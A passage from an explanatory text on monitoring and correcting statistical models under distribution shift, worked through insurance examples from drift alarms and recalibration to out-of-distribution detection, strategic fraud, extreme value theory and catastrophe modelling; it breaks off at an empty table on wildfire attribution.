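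Say the insurer has 2,000 young drivers, so the model predicts 20 claims a month, and it wants to detect a rise to 25. If claims follow a Poisson distribution, the evidence from a month with n claims is the logarithm of how much more probable n is with a mean of 25 than with a mean of 20:

score = n · ln(25/20) − (25 − 20) ≈ 0.223n − 5

The score is positive if there are at least 23 claims. Each month the insurer adds it to a running total and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, so that past good months cannot offset new evidence. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a chosen level, here 4. After the frequency rises, the chart might look like this:

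| Month after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 26 | 23 | 28 | 24 | 27 | 25 |
| Running total | 0.80 | 0.93 | 2.18 | 2.54 | 3.56 | 4.14 |

The alarm comes in the sixth month, although no single month was very unusual. If nothing changes, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e⁴, or about 55 months. A lower level would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

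Repeating an ordinary significance test raises the chance of at least one false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that someone who checks calibration daily at the 5% level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year. Even twelve independent monthly checks have a 46% chance of producing one. The paper presents a monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

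One common way to detect a shift is to start a score at 1 and multiply it after each outcome by a factor whose expected value is 1 if the model is calibrated. In that case, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

None of these methods can work until outcomes are known. An insurer usually hears about a crash quickly, but may not know the cost of a serious injury for years. Suppose it expects injury claims of €10 million a year, each of which takes three years to settle, and a court ruling raises awards by 25% for crashes from January 2026 onwards. The first settlements at the new level arrive in 2029. By then, the insurer has sold three years of policies at the old price and is €7.5 million short, which it cannot recover from those customers.

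Using only the claims that settle early could make matters worse, because simple, cheap claims tend to settle first. Claims handlers' estimates for open cases are available sooner, but they may also be based on past awards. The ruling does not change any application, so monitoring the inputs would not reveal the shift. A lawyer who read the ruling could have warned the insurer in January 2026.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

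When a model's inputs change, the customers may have changed or the records may be faulty. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. If recorded listening falls, users may have lost interest, so more of them will cancel. Or users who are as active as ever may be recorded as listening to nothing because a link between two tables failed.

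Existing ways to estimate current accuracy from old outcomes assume one of these causes. Reweighting with importance weights assumes that the mix of users has changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and reuses the old outcomes, so it assumes that the users are the same and only their records have changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

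| Actual cause | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed link | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Correcting for the wrong cause was worse than not correcting at all, so Leest and colleagues reproduce both changes on old data with known outcomes. They damage the old records in the same way as the new ones, for example by deleting the same share of values, and reweight them using columns that the fault did not affect. They then run the model on these records and score its predictions.

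On the twelve publicly available TableShift tasks, with missing values added, the new method estimated the F1 score with an average error of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.0 for reweighting alone and 4.8 for assuming no change. On LendingClub loans with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a smaller error than the new method, 2.9 points compared with 3.4.

The same test can estimate how much a repair would help by running the model with and without the fault. In a simulated twelve-week case at the streaming service, the most visible fault in week 6 was that many user profiles were missing. Restoring them would have improved the predictions very little, and correcting a table of payment types would have helped most.

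The method missed a sharp fall in accuracy in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. A concept shift is one possibility, since the method depends on similar users still behaving as they did in the old data. The experiments also favoured the method, because the researchers created the faults themselves and, in the main tests, specified for the method which ones were present.

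### Recalibrating and retraining

If the model itself is wrong, the easiest remedy is recalibration, which adjusts its predictions to match recent outcomes without refitting the whole model. The simplest version multiplies every prediction by the same factor. In the motor example, after young drivers' claims rise, the factor is 0.070/0.064 ≈ 1.09.

| | True frequency | Old prediction | After recalibration |
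|---|---|---|---|
| Young drivers | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.131 |
| Older drivers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| Average | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.070 |

The total is now right, but young drivers still pay too little and older drivers pay too much. If older drivers leave for a cheaper rival, the total will soon be wrong again. A separate factor for each age group would solve this, but each factor would depend on fewer claims.

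Retraining can correct more complicated changes, but the insurer must choose how far back the data should go. More months reduce random error, while older months describe a relation that may no longer hold. Suppose the claim frequency of its 2,000 young drivers is about 0.12 and rising steadily by 0.0005 a month. An average over the last w months lags behind the current frequency by about w/2 months, so its expected squared error is roughly

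0.00072/w + (0.00025w)²

where the first part is random error and the second comes from the lag.

| Months of data | Random error | Error from the lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 18 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 60 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Eighteen months is about the best choice here. An insurer with ten times as many young drivers would do best with about eight months, because it has less random error to average out. In practice, both insurers might use whole years, since claims vary with the seasons.

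It is better to drop data from before a sudden change. A method called ADWIN ("adaptive windowing") does this automatically. It keeps a window of recent errors, tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part, and discards the older part if the two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change.

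A short data window is risky for modelling rare losses. Five years of data may suit windscreen claims but not contain a single major flood. Regulation or cost can also rule out continuous recalibration, as *Black-box model risk in finance* notes.

### Adapting without new outcomes

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, using only the new inputs. A system can, for example, rescale the inputs so that their averages match the training data, or adjust the model until its predictions become more confident. This can work well if a new camera makes every picture darker. In the motor example, however, rescaling age could make an older portfolio look like the original one, removing a real difference in risk. More confident predictions are also not necessarily more accurate.

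The proof about detectors applies here too. If the inputs look the same, the method makes the same adjustment whether or not the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, so it cannot correct for that change.

A model can also learn how relations tend to change over time. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, pretrained a model on artificial tables whose causal relations changed gradually. The model received the date of each row and could continue a trend into the future. On 18 datasets, eight of them synthetic, its accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative.

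*When to Trust a PFN* retested this model on its own 14 datasets and found that every harmful shift remained harmful. The model also did worse on three sets of images. This is a harsh test, because many of those shifts were between places or types of image, with no trend over time for the model to extrapolate. For an insurer, the approach seems more promising for gradual inflation in repair costs than for a sudden court ruling.

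### Prediction intervals under shift

An insurer can give a range that allows for error instead of correcting a prediction. Conformal prediction can build such a range around the predictions of almost any model. To predict repair costs with 90% coverage, for example, the insurer takes 99 past claims that it did not use for training and calculates the absolute error |y − f(x)| for each, where y is the actual cost and f(x) is the predicted cost. It takes the 90th smallest error, q, and the range for a new claim is f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

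This works if the old claims and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q. The model does not have to be accurate, but a poor one will produce wide ranges.

The guarantee applies to the average across all claims, so coverage can differ between groups. Suppose the range contains the true cost for 95% of older drivers' claims and 70% of young drivers' claims. If young drivers make 20% of claims, overall coverage is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95% = 90%. If their share rises to 50%, coverage falls to 82.5%, even though repair costs within each group have not changed. Calculating a separate q for each age group prevents this, and accurate importance weights can also restore overall coverage to 90%.

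If the old and new distributions differ by a total variation distance d (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), coverage can fall by up to d. A distance of 0.3 could reduce a 90% guarantee to 60%. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the insurer cannot estimate this distance without new outcomes.

Adaptive versions widen the range after a miss and narrow it slightly after a success. Over a long period, they reach the intended coverage even if conditions keep changing, but coverage can be much lower for months after a sudden change. They also need outcomes to arrive promptly. If injury claims take three years to settle, the ranges will start to widen three years too late.

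## Unfamiliar inputs and opponents who adapt

Drift tests compare whole batches of records, so they can easily miss a single claim of a kind the insurer has never received. Suppose a model sorts photos of damaged cars into dents, scratches and broken glass, and someone sends a photo of an electric car with a burnt battery. None of the three categories is right, but the model still returns one of them.

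### High confidence far from the data

A typical classifier calculates a score zₖ for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities an image classifier assigns to its classes add up to 1 whatever the photo shows, and the largest is the model's confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) gives the example of a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 that classified an 8 as a 3.

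A model's confidence can even rise as inputs move further from its training data. Suppose a model calculates the log-odds that a damaged car is beyond economic repair as 0.5 · age − 5, with age in years. For a 16-year-old car, the oldest in the training data, the log-odds are 3 and the probability is 95%. For a 60-year-old car, the log-odds are 25 and the probability is within a billionth of 100%. But a car that old may be a valuable classic worth repairing.

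Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, have the same problem. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and an input that moves far enough in one direction eventually stays on one piece. On that piece, the class scores almost always grow at different rates, so the confidence approaches 100% as the input moves farther. The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel brightness has a limited range.

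*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an additional class can prevent this. However, the photo of the burnt battery may not be far from the training data in this sense, since most of it shows an ordinary car.

### Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector flags inputs with low confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that low confidence only means that the input doesn't clearly fit one known class over another. A photo with both a dent and a scratch may get low confidence although both kinds of damage are familiar. The burnt battery may get high confidence because its edges resemble broken glass.

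Researchers tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Detectors that used the models' output scores to identify unfamiliar images still accepted more than 60% of them on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

An alternative is the energy score, −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), which depends on the size of the class scores zₖ. Class scores of 10 and 8 give the same confidence as 2 and 0, 88%, but their energies are −10.1 and −2.1. The higher energy, −2.1, suggests a less familiar input.

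Other detectors use a network's features, the numbers it calculates just before the class scores. They measure how far an input's features are from the average for the nearest class, usually allowing for how the features vary together. This fails if the features do not record what is unusual about the input. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether this distance could separate dogs from the familiar classes. The ROC-AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs.

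In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) reduce this problem by using features extracted before the layers that serve only the known classes. They also compare each object only with familiar objects of the same size and position relative to the image border. Their method's ROC-AUC on standard tests was between 0.915 and 0.975.

Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs can help much more than changing the score. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a network to recognise diseases on apple leaves and tested whether it could tell the leaves from other pictures. Two of the methods also used 1,600 miscellaneous images as examples of what is not a leaf.

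| Method | Accuracy on leaves | ROC-AUC, cars | ROC-AUC, textures | ROC-AUC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy | 93.4% | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Energy, with further training on the miscellaneous images | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| An extra class for the miscellaneous images | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Without such examples, the model was usually more confident about a flower than about a leaf. The extra class may not be a complete solution. The leaves all came from one specialised collection and the other pictures did not, so the network may have learned to recognise that collection's style. A flower photographed in the same orchard would be a harder test.

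Li and colleagues found that the extra class can miss outliers that don't resemble its training examples. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else". It flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. They also found that training a network to be uncertain about outliers reduced its accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than 10%.

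### Why density alone can mislead

A detector that estimates the density p(x) of the training inputs and flags any input where it is low can miss unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on photos of animals and vehicles gave a higher density to photos of house numbers than to the photos they had learned from. They traced this partly to differences in how much the two sets of images vary.

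For example, suppose an insurance application has 100 independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest for an applicant who is exactly average on every input, at about e⁵⁰ times its value for a typical applicant. But almost nobody is that average, so such an application is probably invented. A detector that flags low-density inputs would rank it as less suspicious than any real application.

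*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the problem remains even if the density is exactly right, because density depends on how the data are expressed. Suppose cars' fuel consumption is spread evenly between 4 and 10 litres per 100 km, so every value in that range has the same density. In kilometres per litre, the density is about six times as high for the least economical cars as for the most economical. A detector that flags low-density values could then flag the most economical cars just because the analyst changed the units.

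Judging whether an input is unfamiliar requires knowing how much more probable it is among unfamiliar cases than among familiar ones, p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar). A density model fitted to past data estimates only the denominator. Estimating the numerator requires some idea of what unfamiliar cases will look like.

### When detection is impossible

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) develops a result they first published in 2022 on whether any algorithm can do without that idea. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets closer to the lowest error its set of models allows as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must approach that limit for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

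If all combinations are possible, detection is not learnable, because familiar and unfamiliar cases may overlap. Suppose a new type of staged accident produces exactly the same photo as a genuine one, and a share α of the claims with this photo are staged. Accepting such a claim is wrong with probability α, and flagging it is wrong with probability 1 − α. The insurer should accept these claims if α is below ½ and flag them if it is above. But the training data contain no staged accidents of this type, so the insurer cannot estimate α from them, however many records there are.

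Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they do not overlap with familiar ones. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of models that have limited flexibility, can flag any given input and can accept an unlimited number of inputs. Roughly, the familiar inputs could form any pattern, and such models cannot draw a boundary around every pattern. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size have limited flexibility in this sense.

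The result does not rule out useful detectors. Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. When the number of familiar distributions is limited, learnability requires a single rule that does almost as well as possible on the familiar cases and on every kind of unfamiliar case that may occur. An insurer therefore has to decide which kinds of unfamiliar case a detector should find, although the most worrying kinds are those nobody anticipated.

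### Tests on harder kinds of novelty

Benchmarks can make detectors look better than they are. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, studied detectors that developers fit using examples of unfamiliar images. The usual test takes new images from the same source as those examples. Lee and Kang instead tested on a source that had played no part in the fitting. For a simple linear detector, the ROC-AUC was:

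| Detector and test | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Not fitted on any unfamiliar images | 0.891 | 0.808 |
| Fitted, tested on the same source | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Fitted, tested on a new source | 0.917 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, the fitted detector did worse than the unfitted one on a new source. Much of what the fitted detector had learned was how to recognise particular collections of pictures.

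The labels can also be wrong. *ClusterMine* (2025) estimates that about 60% of the content of Places, a common set of "unfamiliar" test images, overlaps with the familiar classes. A detector can therefore lose points for correctly accepting a familiar object.

Broad pretraining has reduced the number of unfamiliar inputs but has not eliminated them. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models that match images with text on 560 unusual concepts, including fictional objects and things that have changed over time. No model recognised 80% of the images in the full set or 60% in a harder subset. On the harder subset, the average was 48.4% for models released in 2022 and 52.4% for those from 2025, with a dip in between. The harder subset somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the researchers chose images that an older model had scored as poor matches. The results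 are also weak evidence about chatbots that can reason in words about what a picture shows.

### People who respond to the model

The burnt battery was unfamiliar by accident, but people may also change an input on purpose because a model uses it. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes this as a game between a jury, which makes the decision, and a contestant who wants a favourable one:

1. The jury publishes a classifier f.
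2. The contestant, whose true features are x, can present features x′ instead at a cost c(x, x′). The contestant chooses the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′).
3. The jury does well if f(x′) matches the correct decision for x.

In practice, an insurer keeps its model secret, but people can often infer the rule from which claims it pays.

Suppose an insurer scores each claim from 0 to 100 on how well the documents support it. Honest claims are spread evenly between 60 and 100 and false ones between 20 and 60, so the insurer pays at once if the score is above 60. Immediate payment is worth €400 to any claimant, and raising the score costs €20 a point, so it is worth raising a score by up to 20 points to be paid at once.

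| Threshold | Cost per point | False claims paid at once | Honest claimants who have to raise their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, before anyone adapts | – | None | None |
| 60 | €20 | Half | None |
| 80 | €20 | None | Half, at an average cost of €200 |
| 80 | €5 | All | Half, at an average cost of €50 |

After people adapt, many claims scoring just above 60 are false, though none were before. The relation between score and honesty changed because the insurer relied on it, which is an example of performative prediction. Raising the threshold to 80 separates honest claims from false ones again, but it disadvantages honest people. If better software cuts the cost of false documents to €5 a point, even a threshold near 100 would deter almost no one from making a false claim.

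The insurer could choose 80 in advance only because it knew the costs. *Strategic Classification* shows that for arbitrary costs, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. It also gives a method that comes close to the best classifier for a natural class of costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) considers a decision-maker who knows neither people's true features nor their costs, and must learn from how they respond to successive classifiers.

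Frequent retraining can also change who adapts to whom. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), people adapt to the rule of a decision-maker who updates slowly, but a decision-maker who updates faster than people adapt ends up following them. In one of the paper's models, both sides prefer that outcome. But an insurer that only reacts to last month's fraud gives up the chance to choose a rule with next month's response in mind.

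### Testing detectors in time order

The usual way to test a model, shuffling the records and holding some back, hides this kind of adaptation. Suppose a new fraud scheme appears each month and produces 100 false claims before its organisers abandon it. A detector catches 90% of false claims from schemes in its training data and 20% of others. If the insurer shuffles a year of claims before splitting them, every scheme appears in the training data and the detector catches about 90% of the false claims in the test set. If the insurer trains the detector on the first nine months and tests it on the last three, it catches 20%.

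*TESSERACT* (2018) reported that published tests of Android malware detectors hid how the detectors would really perform. The tests had trained detectors on apps newer than the ones they had to classify, or had used an unrealistic share of malicious apps.

The second mistake matters because most cases in real use are harmless. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. If half of the test claims are fraudulent, 95% of its alerts are correct. If only 2% are fraudulent, as might be true in practice, 27% of its alerts are correct.

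*TESSERACT* tests a malware detector on successive later periods and averages its performance over them, which shows how quickly it loses accuracy. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) notes that several published models coped poorly with changes in Android apps when tested this way. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. The fraud detection models in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* also did worse in later periods, even after retraining.

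*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes two common responses. Some systems withhold a decision when a file looks too different from past ones. Others keep training on new files and a selection of old ones, including outliers, so that they still recognise earlier malware.

### Generated evidence in insurance claims

Insurers pay many claims based on photos instead of an inspection. The law firm Debevoise points out in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) that image generators can now fabricate such photos. This corresponds to the fall from €20 to €5 a point in the scoring example.

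It is hard to establish how common this fraud has become, because the Association of British Insurers' totals do not separate generated evidence from other fraud. The association's members detected at least 98,400 fraud-related claims in 2024, 12% more than in 2023, but the total value rose by only 2%, to £1.16 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025). The average therefore fell from about £12,900 to £11,800. Insurance News' *UK industry on offensive as fraud costs climb* reports that exaggerated losses were the most common type, at £466 million. If false evidence had become easier to produce, one would expect more frauds of smaller average value, but this pattern has other possible explanations.

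Individual insurers report larger increases:

- Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraudulent claims in 2025, up 71% on 2024. Autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims* reports that Admiral regularly finds manipulated images, including one damaged car that appeared in two claims with different number plates. Admiral links the overall rise to exaggerated claims.
- Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. This was a record, but Recamara, in *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud*, notes that the figures were the first to include Direct Line, which Aviva had bought. Aviva also saw more claims with generated images or altered documents, as eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* reports, though without giving their share.

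These figures are evidence that the practice exists, but they don't measure its scale, and they count only detected fraud. If an insurer receives 1,000 false claims a year and its detection rate improves from 40% to 60%, the number it reports rises from 400 to 600 although fraud has not increased. The number can also fall while fraud grows, if new fakes escape detection.

Undetected fake claims also make the next model worse. The insurer pays them and records them as honest, so retraining teaches the model to treat similar claims as honest.

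### What retraining can and cannot stop

Retraining still helps against repeated schemes. If half of each month's fraud in the earlier example reused old schemes, a retrained detector would catch 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of it. It would also force fraudsters to keep inventing new schemes, which takes time and money. But retraining can do little about the new half, because examples of one kind of fraud do not show what the next kind will look like. Lee and Kang's detectors did worse on new sources for the same reason.

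An insurer can instead make fraud less worthwhile. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) observes that spammers do not want to damage a filter for its own sake, only to benefit from getting past it. The same is true of most insurance fraud, though not of an attacker who wants to cause damage, perhaps to many policyholders at once. If d is the chance of being caught, the expected gain from a false claim is

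(1 − d) · payment − d · penalty − cost of the false evidence

If a false claim pays €2,000, the penalty is €1,000 and the false evidence costs €5, a claimant with a 10% chance of being caught can expect to gain €1,695. With those amounts fixed, the chance of being caught would have to reach about 67% to make the claim unprofitable, which is hard for a model to achieve against new methods of fraud.

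Changing how claims are paid can work better. If the insurer pays a garage for completed repairs instead of sending money to the claimant, a claimant with an undamaged car gains nothing from a false photo unless the garage takes part. Some garages will, as in the earlier fraud ring example, but the insurer can then audit a limited number of businesses instead of every customer's photos.

An insurer can also ask for evidence that is easy to provide for a real loss and hard to fake. In the scoring example, a higher threshold hurt honest claimants because each extra point was equally hard for everyone to gain. Keeping a damaged part for inspection takes an honest driver little effort, but someone without a damaged part has to obtain one.

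Random inspections are useful even against kinds of fraud nobody has anticipated, because a claimant cannot avoid them by changing the model's inputs. Suppose the insurer would otherwise pay 100,000 claims without checking, and 2% of them are a new kind of fake worth €2,000 each. Inspecting every claim at €100 would cost €10 million to find €4 million of fraud. Inspecting a random 1% would cost €100,000 and find about 20 false claims, if the inspectors recognise them. That is too few to deter anyone, but enough to reveal the new method and provide some correctly labelled examples for training the next model.

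## Pricing losses that have no precedent

An insurer can learn about a new kind of fraud by inspecting claims at random, because claims arrive every day, but it cannot sample hurricanes or city fires this way. Under European rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years, yet useful loss records rarely go back more than a few decades.

### What thirty years of data can show

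Suppose a catastrophe would cost an insurer €100 million and has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year. The chance that it appears at least once in 30 years of data is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. If its yearly chance doubles to 1 in 100, the chance of seeing it in the data rises to 26%. The expected cost also doubles, from €500,000 to €1 million a year, but in both cases the data most likely contain no such catastrophe.

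An analyst who thinks annual catastrophe rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 equally plausible should change that view only slightly after thirty quiet years. Such a run has a probability of 0.740 at the higher rate and 0.860 at the lower, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 0.740/(0.740 + 0.860) ≈ 46%. Rejecting a rate of 1 in 100 at the usual 5% level would take about 300 quiet years. If the true rate is 1 in 200 and the catastrophe occurs once in the thirty years, its observed frequency is 1 in 30, nearly seven times the true rate.

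Selling more policies does not make up for a short record of catastrophes. An insurer that covers a million houses on one coast has plenty of data on burst pipes, but thirty years of records still include only thirty hurricane seasons.

### Predictions beyond the largest past loss

An insurer has to extrapolate to price a storm stronger than any in its records. Suppose the damage to a house, as a share of its value, is (v/300)³, where v is the wind speed in km/h. The insurer does not know this rule and has claims only for winds up to 150 km/h.

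| | Damage at 150 km/h | Damage at 240 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| True relation | 12.5% | 51% |
| Decision tree | 11% | 11% |
| ReLU network | 12.5% | 35% |

A decision tree sorts the training rows into groups and predicts the average of the group a new case falls into. If its last group covers winds from 140 to 150 km/h, every stronger wind falls into that group too. Predictions from boosted trees level off in the same way.

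A ReLU network's predictions eventually follow a straight line outside the range of its training data. The figure of 35% is based on the assumption that this line has the same slope as the true curve at 150 km/h. Another network with the same test score might follow a steeper or flatter line, which is another example of underspecification. Testing cannot reveal these errors because the test set also contains no winds above 150 km/h.

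An analyst who knew that damage grows with the cube of wind speed could fit the one remaining constant to the old claims and correctly predict the damage at 240 km/h. But that knowledge would have to come from engineering, and even this rule fails above 300 km/h, where it predicts damage greater than the value of the house.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory provides a mathematical reason to prefer one form of extrapolation for large losses. The analyst picks a high threshold u and looks only at how far losses exceed it. For a wide range of loss distributions, the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution more and more closely as u rises:

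P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ describes how quickly larger losses become rare. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), and very large losses are extremely rare. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. The variance is infinite when ξ is at least ½. The average loss is also infinite when ξ is at least 1, so no finite premium would be enough to pay the expected claims under unlimited cover.

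Suppose an insurer has one loss above €10 million a year on average, and σ is €10 million. The loss it should expect to exceed once in 200 years is

u + (σ/ξ) · (200^ξ − 1)

| Shape ξ | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | €63 million |
| 0.2 | €104 million |
| 0.4 | €193 million |

Thirty years of data would contain about 30 of these large losses. If the true shape ξ is 0.2, the standard error of its estimate is roughly 1.2/√30 ≈ 0.22, so all the shape values in the table lie within about one standard error of the true value. Errors in σ partly offset errors in ξ, but the estimated loss could still easily fall anywhere between €65 million and €170 million. A lower threshold would provide more losses to fit, but many would be ordinary losses that do not follow the form of the tail.

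The theory also assumes that past and future excesses come from the same distribution. If storms above the threshold become twice as common, the €104 million loss becomes a 1-in-100-year event even though σ and ξ are unchanged. Analysts can let the parameters vary with temperature, for example, but then they have more parameters to estimate from the same 30 losses. The method can only extrapolate to larger losses of a kind that has already occurred, so past windstorms provide no information about the cost of a faulty software update.

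### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations where people can calculate a probability or estimate it from many similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations where they can do neither. Windscreen claims are a risk in Knight's sense, while the first claims for damage by a new technology are closer to uncertainty.

One objection is that the distinction makes no practical difference, because anyone willing to quote a price must have some probability in mind. This is nearly right for a single policy. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a €1 million loss at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 200 and 1 in 50. An insurer that trusts them equally can average these to about 0.87% and expect to pay about €8,700 a year.

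The difference appears when the insurer sells 10,000 of these policies. If each had a known and independent 0.87% chance of a loss, the insurer would expect 87 claims a year, with a standard deviation of about 9. But if one of the experts is right about all the policies, it should expect 10, 50 or 200 claims, depending on which expert is right. Selling more policies averages out luck, but not a mistake about the probability they all share. Insurers commonly respond to this kind of doubt by charging more than the expected cost, limiting how much they will pay, or excluding the risk.

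### Catastrophe models

Hurricane Andrew struck the coast south of Miami in August 1992 and cost insurers about $15 billion, far more than any earlier hurricane. Several insurers became insolvent. Many insurers had set the catastrophe part of their premiums by averaging their own past losses. But Florida had seen few severe hurricanes since the mid-1960s, while the number and value of its coastal houses had grown greatly. Within hours of landfall, Applied Insurance Research, founded by Karen Clark in 1987, used a computer model to estimate that losses could exceed $13 billion. Many insurers had expected much smaller losses. After Andrew, such models became standard in the industry.

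A catastrophe model calculates losses in four steps:

1. Events: it generates thousands of possible storms, each with a path, a strength and a yearly chance of occurring.
2. Hazard: it works out the wind speed that each storm would produce at each insured building.
3. Damage: it converts wind speed into a share of the building's value, using a separate curve for each type of construction.
4. Insured loss: it applies the terms of each policy, such as the deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears), and adds up the results.

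In this example, 1,000 houses worth €300,000 each are exposed to the same wind, and each policy has a deductible of 2% of the house's value. Damage follows the cube rule above, and only three storms are possible.

| Yearly chance | Wind speed | Damage | Insured loss | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 120 km/h | 6.4% | €13.2 million | €0.66 million |
| 1 in 100 | 180 km/h | 21.6% | €58.8 million | €0.59 million |
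| 1 in 250 | 240 km/h | 51.2% | €147.6 million | €0.59 million |

The average cost is €1.84 million a year, or €1,840 per house. About two thirds of all thirty-year periods contain neither of the two stronger storms, and an insurer looking back on such a period would typically estimate the cost at around €660 per house. Insurers in Florida made roughly this mistake.

The model divides a total loss that nobody can estimate from experience into parts that specialists can study separately. A town may have no record of a severe hurricane, but meteorologists can pool storms from the whole coast and use physics to work out which others are possible. They calculate wind speeds from a storm's air pressure, size and movement, and the terrain it crosses. Engineers derive damage curves from past claims and from tests on roofs and windows. Where a type of building has produced few claims, they rely on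 judgement. Somebody also has to judge how much repair costs will rise when thousands of people need a builder in the same month.

Some of these judgements have a large effect on the price. Doubling the assumed yearly chance of the strongest storm, from 1 in 250 to 1 in 125, raises the average cost by 32%. The record is too short to show which figure is right, so two competent teams can disagree. But the insurer can see which assumption matters and question the people who made it, which it couldn't do if it only averaged past losses.

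### A climate outside the record

Wildfire is harder to model than wind because people start many of the fires, embers carry them from house to house, and the amount of vegetation changes from year to year. In January 2025, fires in and around Los Angeles destroyed more than 16,000 buildings and cost insurers roughly $40 billion.

California had long required home insurers to base the catastrophe part of their prices on at least 20 years of past losses. Since the end of 2024 it has let them use approved wildfire models. The state's insurance regulator completed its first review, of a model by the data company Verisk, in July 2025. Such a review can examine a model's data and methods, but it cannot check the model's estimate of a 1-in-200-year loss against experience, because the regulator's loss records go back no further than the insurers'.

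A warmer climate also takes a model's inputs outside the range of its training data. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (Chou, Zeger and Huynh, 2025) examines how this affects machine-learning models of California wildfires. Attribution means estimating how much of the chance of an event is due to climate change. The data covered 17,910 days of fire between 2003 and 2020. On 380 of those days, or 2.1%, the fire grew by more than 10,000 acres.

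The researchers trained five kinds of model, and a combination of all five, to predict extreme fire growth from weather and land. They then changed each day's temperature and the dryness of the air and dead vegetation to match either a pre-industrial climate or the climate at the end of this century under very high emissions. They kept wind, rain and terrain the same. Nobody can observe fires in an imagined climate, so the researchers measured the models' errors in simulations with known probabilities.

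| | Pre-industrial climate | End of century, very high emissions |
|---|---|---|
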